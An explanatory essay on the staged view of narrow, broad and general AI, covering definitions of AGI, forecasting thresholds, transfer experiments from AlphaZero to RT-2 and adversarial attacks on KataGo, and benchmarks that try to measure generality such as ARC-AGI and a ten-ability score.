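# Narrow and general AI: the staged view, and whether general intelligence is a realistic prospect within 50 years

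## What narrow, broad and general AI mean, and where the stages come from

Narrow AI, broad AI and general AI are three stages in the development of artificial intelligence. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A broad system works across many tasks, domains and kinds of data, but doesn't match the range of a human mind. A general system would be comparable to a person across all cognitive tasks. Many writers call this last stage artificial general intelligence, or AGI; others call it human-level AI or generic intelligence.

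### The IBM and MIT scheme and its dates

The three-part version comes from IBM, which brought it to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran from 2017 to 2026. The lab describes narrow AI as the ability to perform specific tasks at a superhuman rate. Its examples include chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, voice assistance, translation and image classification. Broad AI combines several streams of data, learns more efficiently and flexibly, and works across tasks and domains. (Researchers call each kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or robot movement, a modality, and a system that handles several of them is multimodal.) The lab describes general AI as the complex reasoning and full autonomy long imagined in science fiction.

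That description relies too heavily on the word "superhuman". A system is narrow if it can do only a small range of tasks, however well or badly it does them. A mediocre spam filter is as narrow as a world-beating chess program, and the voice assistants of the 2010s were narrow but hardly superhuman.

David Cox, the lab's director, told the podcast Voices in AI in 2019 that the scheme grew out of the Global Technology Outlook, IBM's yearly attempt to predict the future. He liked the scheme because it made an argument less heated. In it, narrow AI was powerful but fundamentally limited, general AI was an interesting discussion for another day, and broad AI was the thing to work on. When the interviewer asked whether broad AI was simply bigger and better narrow AI, Cox said no. He wanted to "press the reset button" without throwing away what worked, by joining neural networks, which learn statistical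 patterns from examples, to symbolic programs, which follow explicit logic. He complained that the neural networks of the day missed the point of images. He said a captioning system given a picture of an aeroplane about to crash would describe an aeroplane on the tarmac.

In the same conversation, Cox compared the work of the time to climbing a mountain to reach the moon, since the climber gets closer but can never arrive that way. He thought there was "a strong flavor of that" in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Whether narrow methods lead to general ones at all is a question of fact, even though the word "stages" suggests that they do.

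IBM's dates for general AI are loose and inconsistent. In *AI Frontiers*, a slide deck from his time as a vice president of IBM Research, Gil (2017) placed general AI at "2050 and beyond", and IBM presentations of 2018 and 2019 kept the phrase. Enderle (2019), a columnist who attended an IBM presentation in September 2019, reported in *IBM, MIT, and Three Critical Processes Changing Our AI Future* that IBM researchers believed the first general AI, able to perform like a human, was around 50 years away, or about 2069. He warned that a 50-year prediction amounts to having no clue how long something will take, and that the field kept advancing faster than earlier forecasts.

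The lab also had little confidence in its own figure. It wrote that some scientists thought general AI possible around 2050, but called the estimate "really little more than guesswork" and added that others say it will never be possible. Cox thought scientists were better at "if" questions than at "when" questions. His guess on "if" was yes, perhaps within the lifetimes of people then living. Nobody in this group claimed to have a method for predicting when general AI would arrive. One research organisation produced two figures nineteen years apart within about two years, so neither is strong evidence of the real date.

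### Older names: strong AI, AGI, superintelligence

The goal of human-level AI is much older than the division into stages. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces that goal to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which started the field. For the conference's organisers, "artificial intelligence" included the general kind. A separate name for general AI became useful only after decades in which most working programs did one thing each.

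In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished weak AI, which uses the computer as a tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with understanding and other cognitive states of its own. Many popular accounts treat these terms as synonyms for narrow and general AI, but Searle's distinction has no bearing on how many tasks a machine can do. Even if a computer could do every office job in the world, that would not settle whether it had a mind. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine has it.

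Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg came up with the same term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper he co-wrote. Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book he and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. In that book, AGI meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

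Gubrud cared whether the machine could take over the work, while Goertzel and Pennachin focused on its ability to learn work that nobody had prepared it for. Both demands still appear in current definitions, and a system could meet one well before the other.

Popular accounts usually leave out the broad stage and go from artificial narrow intelligence to AGI to artificial superintelligence, which outperforms every human. A forecast of superintelligence needs its own argument, separate from any forecast of AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) divides AGI itself into three stages, from "embryonic" to "ultimate", and places the best systems of its day in the lowest. A chatbot that would be broad AI under IBM's scheme therefore counts as an early AGI under this one.

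### What the stages run together

On Gil's slide, narrow AI performs a single task in a single domain with superhuman accuracy. Broad AI performs many tasks across many domains, uses several modalities and makes decisions that people can follow. General AI learns and reasons across domains and has broad autonomy. At least four things change from narrow to general AI: the breadth of tasks, the level of performance, the number of modalities, and how much the system does without human direction.

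These four need not increase together. A chess engine plays a whole game without help and beats every human player, but it does only one task. A program that transcribes speech by listening and reading lips is multimodal and also does a single task. A text-only system may write recipes, contracts and computer code, a wide range of tasks in one modality. The owner of a very capable general system may insist on approving its every action. Someone who predicts "general AI" in 2050 is giving one date for all four, and may be thinking mainly of whichever seems hardest.

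Morris and colleagues separate performance from generality and use them as the two axes of a table. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The table's examples date from 2023.

| Level of performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
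|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
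| 4: virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: superhuman (better than all humans) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; this cell is superintelligence |

To be rated general at a given performance level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few is not enough. Autonomy has a separate scale, on which AI goes from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but people still choose which level to use. AGI requires the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help. It does not require physical skill, although that adds to generality. Nor does it require deployment, because law or public opinion might keep a capable system off the market.

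Stockfish, a chess engine, is in the bottom left cell of the table, for superhuman narrow systems. The ChatGPT of September 2023 is rated general and emerging. Morris and colleagues judged such chatbots competent at short essays and simple programming, but only emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when it does very well on some tasks and very badly on others that people find no harder. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that these chatbots were already AGI because they were general, which was the property that mattered. Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough without reliability. The two sides disagree far more about the definition of AGI than about what the chatbots could do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) repeats the "emerging" rating for systems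 of about 2024. Neither that rating nor the 2023 one covers the models of 2026.

A typical adult is harder to place than either machine. Above the emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. For everyday conversation or common-sense reasoning, the comparison group includes nearly every adult, and a typical one is near the 50th percentile, the threshold for "competent". In tax law, organic chemistry or Portuguese, the same person may have no training and so belong with the unskilled humans of level 1, "emerging". If the list of tasks includes every skill that some group of adults has, every adult, typical or not, is only "emerging" on most of it. A competent AGI would then have to match an average accountant, an average chemist and an average translator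 all at once, which no human does.

The paper can also be read less strictly. Morris and colleagues would withhold the label from a system that failed several tasks that "people can typically do", and they note that individual people have gaps and are still generally intelligent. The typical adult would count as both competent and general if tested on things people typically do. The paper does not specify a list of these tasks or propose a benchmark. It describes the share of tasks a system must pass only as probably very high and probably below 100%.

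Critics have found other gaps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the table treats generality as either present or absent, and proposed five degrees of it based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restores a "broad" column between narrow and general, for varied and complex tasks across several domains, and places the language models of its day between broad and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that the table comes from a laboratory that builds AI. These defects are serious for anyone who wants to certify a system as AGI, but they matter less here, where the table's main use is to make forecasters specify how broad and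 how capable a system they mean.

### Three thresholds

Definitions of AGI fall at different levels of the general column, and three thresholds are enough to sort most forecasts. Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, with competent AGI. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with virtuoso AGI, two levels up. A third definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

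The lowest threshold requires a system to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical adult. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored above the sample's median on every mental faculty tested would do at least as well as half of those people on each one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a slightly higher bar, the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". Neither definition mentions wages or requires a robot.

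The labour threshold is much higher. Unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than the workers who do it for a living, a condition called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in surveys of researchers. Because the threshold covers every task rather than most, one task on which machines fall short is enough to delay it. A machine that can do a task but uses $500 of computing for work worth $50 does not meet the threshold.

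The strictest threshold expressly includes physical work. "Every task" literally includes it too, but many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, and someone who has those in mind may not be thinking of physical work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, counts cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his tests for AGI, and no program can pass that test without a body. Surveys use a related term, full automation of labour (FAOL), for the point at which machines could fully automate every occupation. Reaching that point requires dexterous, durable and cheap hardware, which better software alone will not provide.

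### What a forecast says

"Within 50 years", counted from 2026, means by about 2076. The probability of general AI by that date depends on the threshold, and part of the dependence is plain logic. Machines that do all work, manual work included, better and more cheaply than people have also met the labour threshold for cognitive work, and machines that have met that one can do most cognitive tasks as well as a typical adult. A stricter event can never be more probable than a looser one that it contains. For any year *t*, therefore:

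P(physical work included by *t*) ≤ P(labour threshold for cognitive work by *t*) ≤ P(typical-adult threshold by *t*)

A hypothetical forecaster might put the chance of AI reaching the typical-adult threshold by 2076 at 85%, the labour threshold for cognitive work at 60%, and the labour threshold with physical work included at 35%. If asked whether AGI will come within 50 years, she could truthfully answer "very likely", "more likely than not" or "probably not", depending on which threshold she used.

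A forecast can be given as a probability by a date or as a median. A forecaster's median year is the one by which she thinks general AI has a 50% chance of arriving. A survey's median forecast is the middle respondent's answer, often the middle of all the respondents' 50% years. Neither median shows how sure anyone is. Two people can share a median of 2060 while one gives a 90% chance by 2076 and the other 55%, because the second thinks general AI may take centuries if it has not arrived by 2060. Someone who thinks there is more than a 50% chance that general AI will never arrive has no median year.

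A forecast may also depend on a condition. If a forecaster's median is 2055 assuming that general AI arrives at some point, and she gives that assumption a 70% chance, her probability of general AI by 2055 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Quoting the year without the condition would imply that she thinks the probability is 50%.

Whether AI will reach a given threshold within 50 years is a separate question from how far present systems fall short of it. Systems that are far from the threshold today may still reach it in that time, while closer ones may not if no known method can produce the last few abilities they lack.

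By these standards, the IBM and MIT dates are barely forecasts. "2050 and beyond" gives an earliest date but no latest one. The lab's remark that general AI "could be possible" around 2050 includes no probability. Only the "around 50 years" that Enderle reported resembles a central estimate. Treated as a median, it implies at least a 50% chance of general AI by 2076, but he attributed nothing that specific to IBM's researchers.

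## Experiments on transfer: from single-task programs to multimodal models

Experiments can partly answer whether narrow methods can produce general systems. Researchers train a system on one task, then measure whether that training helps or harms its performance on another. They call a benefit "transfer" and a harm "negative transfer". People transfer skills constantly. For example, someone who has driven a car for years can manage a van within minutes. The best-known game-playing systems of the 2010s had almost no ability to transfer skills in this way.

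### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs move probabilities, **p**, and a number, v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The search then explores many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves the search has rarely tried. How often the search visits each move gives a second, better set of move probabilities, **π**, from which AlphaZero picks its move.

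Training begins with random play. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game to the end, which gives an actual result, z. It then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is large when the network predicted the winner poorly. The middle term is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The network therefore learns to produce in one step what the search needed many continuations to find. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

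AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated its training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 games and lost eight.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters every time. Each network's inputs describe the board and pieces of one game, and its outputs are that game's moves, so a chess network has no output for placing a Go stone. A trained shogi network also cannot play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind used the same architecture and almost all the same settings for the three games, which is a real advance on chess programs that experts had tuned by hand for decades. But people still had to encode each game's rules and start a new training run,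 and the result was three narrow systems.

### Altered versions of Breakout

Chess and Go are very different games, so a fairer test of transfer changes the task only slightly. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the standard game with A3C, then a leading algorithm for learning by trial and error, and tested it on altered versions with no further training. They compared it with their own design, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans backward from the reward.

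Schema Networks work from a list of objects, whereas A3C normally gets only the pixels of the screen. To make the comparison fairer, Kansky and colleagues also trained a version of A3C with extra input marking the shapes on the screen and the position of the paddle. The average scores per game were:

| Version of Breakout | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
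| Standard | no score given | no score given | 36.33 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A person who had learned the standard game would hardly notice the higher paddle. In another test, hitting a brick gained or lost a point depending on its colour. The colours were scattered at random during training, but in the test all the bricks that gained points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference for either side and scored close to zero.

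The table omits A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered its score. Its scores also varied widely from game to game. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports a separate experiment that includes this comparison, in which A3C scored over 400 points on ordinary Breakout and never more than 3 on altered versions. Training the old network further on the altered game did no better than the alternatives, and in some cases the old training was a handicap.

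So A3C had learned which way to move the paddle for the particular screens used in its training, but nothing as general as "keep the paddle under the ball". Kansky and colleagues concluded that learning causal relationships was essential for general intelligence. That goes further than their evidence, since their system relied on someone else's software to pick out the objects and played in a simplified world without chance or uncertainty.

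### A hole in superhuman Go

Go allows us to test whether a network that has mastered its game, rather than merely scored well at it, is sturdier. KataGo, an open-source program, learns by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

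The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one continuation tried in the search). Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by building a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround that group, and then surrounding the ring of KataGo's stones around it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

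A strong Go player on the research team studied the games and learned to do this by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and still won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the method as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other players have since used it against several other leading Go programs.

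KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by starting a small share of its training games, from December 2022, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but started winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two of their own, one of which put KataGo and an adversary through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table shows how new adversaries fared against the repaired networks.

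| Repair | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, network of December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same, network of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
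| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

For scale, KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network, in case the original type was at fault, but ring attacks beat that one too. They suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

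The repairs did help. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, reports that KataGo's December 2023 network lost less often with more search, dropping from 65% of games at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make finding an attack require too much computation. The contest also favoured the adversary, which could probe a frozen opponent without limit. No human player has faced that, so it's hard to be sure that no human has a similar weakness.

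People need much less instruction than KataGo to fix this problem. A novice can learn from a short explanation how to avoid losing a ring of stones of any shape. KataGo trained on a great many examples and still failed when the ring was longer or the group inside it was smaller. KataGo's developer made the same observation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, noting that the later attacks were mostly still ring attacks.

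### How one network handles several modalities

The networks described so far had one kind of input and one kind of output. Multimodal models can handle several. Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, used one network with one set of parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail how it works.

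The system begins by turning everything into tokens, the small units in which language models handle text. Gato divides text into pieces of words and gives each piece a number below 32,000. It cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Button presses are whole numbers already. Robot movements are continuous quantities, so Gato rescales each one to lie between −1 and 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 equal bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. A rescaled torque of 0.5 falls three-quarters of the way up, in bin 768, and becomes token 32,768. (Gato did not handle sound, but other models do so along the same lines, by cutting a recording into short slices.)

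Next, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers whose length is the same for text, actions and images. The vectors for text and actions come from a table that the model learns in training, while a small extra network produces the vectors for image squares. The main network then processes a patch of sky and the word "sky" in the same way. Google built PaLM-E in 2023 by taking an existing language model and training encoders to turn camera images into vectors of the size that the language model used for words. Its input could then mix pictures and words, with a picture in the middle of a sentence where a noun might go.

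Training consists of prediction. The network receives a sequence of tokens and must give a high probability to whichever token comes next. For a sequence s₁, s₂, …, the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

where m(l) is 1 if the token at position l is text or an action, and 0 otherwise. Gato thus learned to predict words and movements, but it took in images without having to predict them. To control a robot, it predicts the next action tokens, the software converts them back into movements, and the camera's new image joins the end of the sequence.

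Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing. Gato had no reinforcement learning stage. It learned to act by imitating recordings, most of them made by programs that had each learned a single task by trial and error.

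### Does joint training help?

A network that performs many tasks may still be a collection of narrow systems. It shows transfer if training on one task improves its performance on the others.

Experiments with Gato produced mixed evidence of transfer. Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of its training, then gave versions of the network a limited number of demonstrations of each. Some versions had trained on all the other data, some only on text and images, and some had no earlier training.

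| New task | After training on all the data | After training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Worse than no earlier training |
| Gathering apples in a simulated 3D world | Near the maximum, but training in the same simulator did as well | Some benefit |
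| Boxing on the Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

The apple task has fairly natural-looking images, so practice at describing photographs could plausibly help with it, but Boxing looks like nothing else in the data. Gato also needed retraining on the demonstrations for each new task, because it could process only 1,024 tokens at once, too few to learn the task from examples in its input.

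Gato's most impressive result came from a real robot arm. Every stacking episode in its training data showed the arm putting a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours, and trained Gato on them along with some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. The gain was large, but the new task was very similar to the old one. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 successful stacks with the real arm and 387,000 in simulation.

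In 2023 the evidence for transfer from the web to robots became stronger. *PaLM-E* tested a model that plans a robot's steps in words and leaves the movements to separate programs. In one set of tasks the robot had to work out how to grasp and stack objects, with only 320 training examples for each of two kinds of planning problem. Adding data from other robots and a large collection of images and text from the web more than doubled the model's success rate. Less than a tenth of the full mixture involved robots. Language training also helped when there were more objects on the table than in any training example. A model without it hardly generalised to those scenes.

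RT-2, also from Google, controlled the robot's arm directly. It wrote each movement as a string of eight numbers, in the same form as text. *RT-2* (2023) compared the model with several baselines in about 6,000 trials, including RT-1, a model built only for robot control. RT-1 and RT-2 learned from the same robot data, which 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. They did about equally well on more than 200 tasks from that data, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with objects, backgrounds and rooms that the data did not contain.

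The gap widened on instructions that required outside knowledge, such as moving a can to the person wearing glasses or an apple to a cup of the same colour. On these, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. RT-2 was also up to 1,600 times larger, so this comparison alone can't show that the web data caused the improvement. But RT-2 generalised better when its final training mixed web data with robot data than when it used robot data alone, which suggests that the web data helped.

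RT-2's designers said they didn't expect it to learn new movements from the web, but it could connect the movements it already had with new words and objects. A robot with no examples of shirt folding in its own data may learn from web pages what a shirt is, but not the motions for folding one. The largest version was also slow, producing one to three actions a second.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) tested whether robots could learn from one another. It pooled 60 datasets from 22 types of robot and trained the RT-1 and RT-2 designs on the combined data. The project reported positive transfer, meaning that robots performed better because of data gathered on other robots. This evidence matters most for physical work, because each laboratory has little data of its own and the web has no large supply of recorded arm movements to add to it.

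### More modalities and more generality

Training on text and images helped Gato gather apples but made it worse at assembly. Training helped where it shared something with the new task, such as natural-looking scenes or the meaning of words. A modality that shares nothing with a task doesn't improve performance on it, and may even make a small network worse at it. The experiments therefore don't show that each new modality brings a system closer to general AI.

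A list of the modalities a model accepts also doesn't show how good it is at each one. Google's PaLI was a leading model for images and text when PaLM-E's designers tested it, without robot training, on scenes of objects on a table. They asked which objects were on the left, on the right or in the centre, and which were above or below others. PaLI could not solve these problems, though most children could. It had trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, but captions seldom include where everything is. Its profile was jagged even within a single modality.

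Researchers disagree about how to fix such gaps. Kansky and colleagues thought a system needed objects and causes built into its design. RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects and rooms without these by drawing on far more data, which is evidence against their view. However, *PaLM-E* reports a result that supports it. In the stacking problems with few examples, a version whose image encoder had learned to separate a scene into three-dimensional objects performed best, beating the version that had all the extra training data. More data and better structure both worked, and these experiments give no reason to think a designer has to choose between them.

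### General models against specialists

Broad training can leave a general model worse at individual tasks than specialist models. Gato, a general model, reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size and design on Atari alone, it beat the average human on 44 of 51. On the hardest level of BabyAI, which tests instruction-following in a simple grid world, Gato scored 75%, while two programs trained on nothing else scored 77% and 90%.

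Gato fell short partly because it was small. Reed and colleagues kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time, and its performance was still improving with model size. Hundreds of tasks had to share those parameters, whereas the Atari specialist used all of its parameters for Atari. A larger network would reduce the interference between tasks. The RT-2 results are consistent with this explanation, because a much larger general model matched the specialist robot model on familiar tasks and beat it on unfamiliar ones.

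Imitation sets another limit, because a model that learns by copying usually ends up about as good as the players it copies. The seven games on which the Atari specialist fell short were exactly those on which its teachers had played below the human average. AlphaZero did not have this limit because it learned from the results of its own games, which is a strong reason to add reinforcement learning to a general model.

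Whether a general model has to beat specialised programs depends on what a forecaster means by general AI. A language model that can run Stockfish and read off its moves plays chess as well as Stockfish. It could also use programs that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins, much as a human meteorologist uses forecasting software. This is enough for the labour threshold, which concerns whether machines can do the work, but it is weaker evidence of what the general model itself has learned.

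### From transfer to human-level generality

Reports of these experiments usually count tasks, and the counts can make the tasks seem more varied than they are. Of Gato's 604 tasks, 254 took place in a single 3D simulator, 79 were Atari games, and only eight were collections of text or images. Gato scored more than halfway from random to expert play on over 450 tasks, which is an achievement, but none of them resembles preparing a tax return. Doing most of the tasks on a list shows generality only if the list is a fair sample of what people do, and nobody drew up these lists for that purpose.

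The word "unseen" needs the same care. RT-2 put a strawberry in the right bowl although the task was missing from its robot data, but the web has many pictures and descriptions of strawberries and bowls. RT-2 had applied existing knowledge to an arm it could already control. Under Goertzel and Pennachin's notion of general AI, a system must also be able to learn to solve problems that nobody knew about when it was built. As training data comes to include most of what people have written and photographed, such problems become harder to find, and it becomes harder to prove that they are new.

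The failures are also limited as evidence. A3C's collapse in Breakout shows only what one algorithm learned from one game, and RT-2's results with new objects six years later are a good reason not to conclude from it that neural networks can't generalise. The ring attacks are more troubling, because they still worked after skilled people tried to fix the programs, in a game with simple rules. But those programs had learned only Go.

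These experiments don't show when general AI might arrive. Each compares two systems from about the same time, such as RT-2 and RT-1, and finds that one is better by some factor. To forecast as far as 2076, we would need to know how quickly such gains accumulate and whether they continue when the new task is far from anything in the training data. The new tasks in these experiments were usually close to the training data.

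## Tests that try to measure generality

A convincing test of general intelligence would use problems unlike anything in a system's training data and cover the whole range of human mental abilities. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers) do neither. Two projects have each made a serious attempt to meet one of these requirements. *A Definition of AGI*, the source of the "well-educated adult" standard mentioned earlier, covers the range of abilities. The ARC-AGI series uses problems that should be new to whoever attempts them.

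### How a high score can mislead

The most familiar reason to distrust a score is that the model may have practised on similar problems. Test designers used to prevent this by keeping the questions secret, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) why secrecy no longer works well. A company can have a model write new puzzles in the style of the published examples, solve them, check its answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few secret ones will differ much from those the model has practised.

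The foundation believes this happened to its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. The model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC material in training, although that doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

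The choice of tests also matters, because accurate averages for the same model can make it look strong or weak. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026. Astra's three best scores are 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 97.6% on research-level mathematics and 72.6% on operating a computer, which average 90%. Its three worst, on command-line work, expert exam questions and automation tasks, average 52%.

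The usual choice of benchmarks also makes AI systems look more general than they are. Benchmark designers like problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) do best in those same subjects, because training needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The abilities that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to improve.

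### Ten abilities and one score

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the 32 co-authors of his 2025 paper took their list of abilities from psychology instead. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts human mental abilities into broad groups, using about a century of data on which tests the same people tend to do well on. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten such abilities, gives them equal weight, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. A score of 100% on all ten would count as AGI. The paper reports these scores for two OpenAI models:

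| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

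Long-term memory storage means keeping what one has recently learned, such as the gist of a story or a correction a user made some time ago. Retrieval covers how fluently a system draws on what it already knows, and whether it makes things up. Most of the tasks are easy for people. For example, one general knowledge question is what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete.

The test has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks by hand and make up new examples, so a developer can't simply train on the answers. The drawback is that two testers may give the same model different scores.

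There is little reason to trust a straight-line projection from the two averages, which would reach 100% in about 2029. The 30-point gain came from seven abilities, two of which have no room left to improve. The other three abilities, including memory storage, did not improve at all. How soon a system reaches 100% therefore depends on when someone fixes those three, which can't be predicted from two averages.

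### What an average hides

An average also treats ten points of mathematics as a full replacement for ten points of memory. The power mean makes this assumption adjustable. For n scores s₁, …, s_n and an exponent p, it is

M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s_nᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which is 57 for GPT-5's ten scores. With p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores average 7.005, and squaring that gives about 49. Low scores now pull the total down more than high scores lift it. As p approaches 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, which is zero because one of the scores is zero.

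If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, so strengths shouldn't be able to buy off a severe gap. He doesn't choose a single exponent. He calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

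AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp

This measure greatly reduces the overall score of a system with uneven results across the ten areas, but not that of a system with ten equal scores, which gets the same result at every exponent. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

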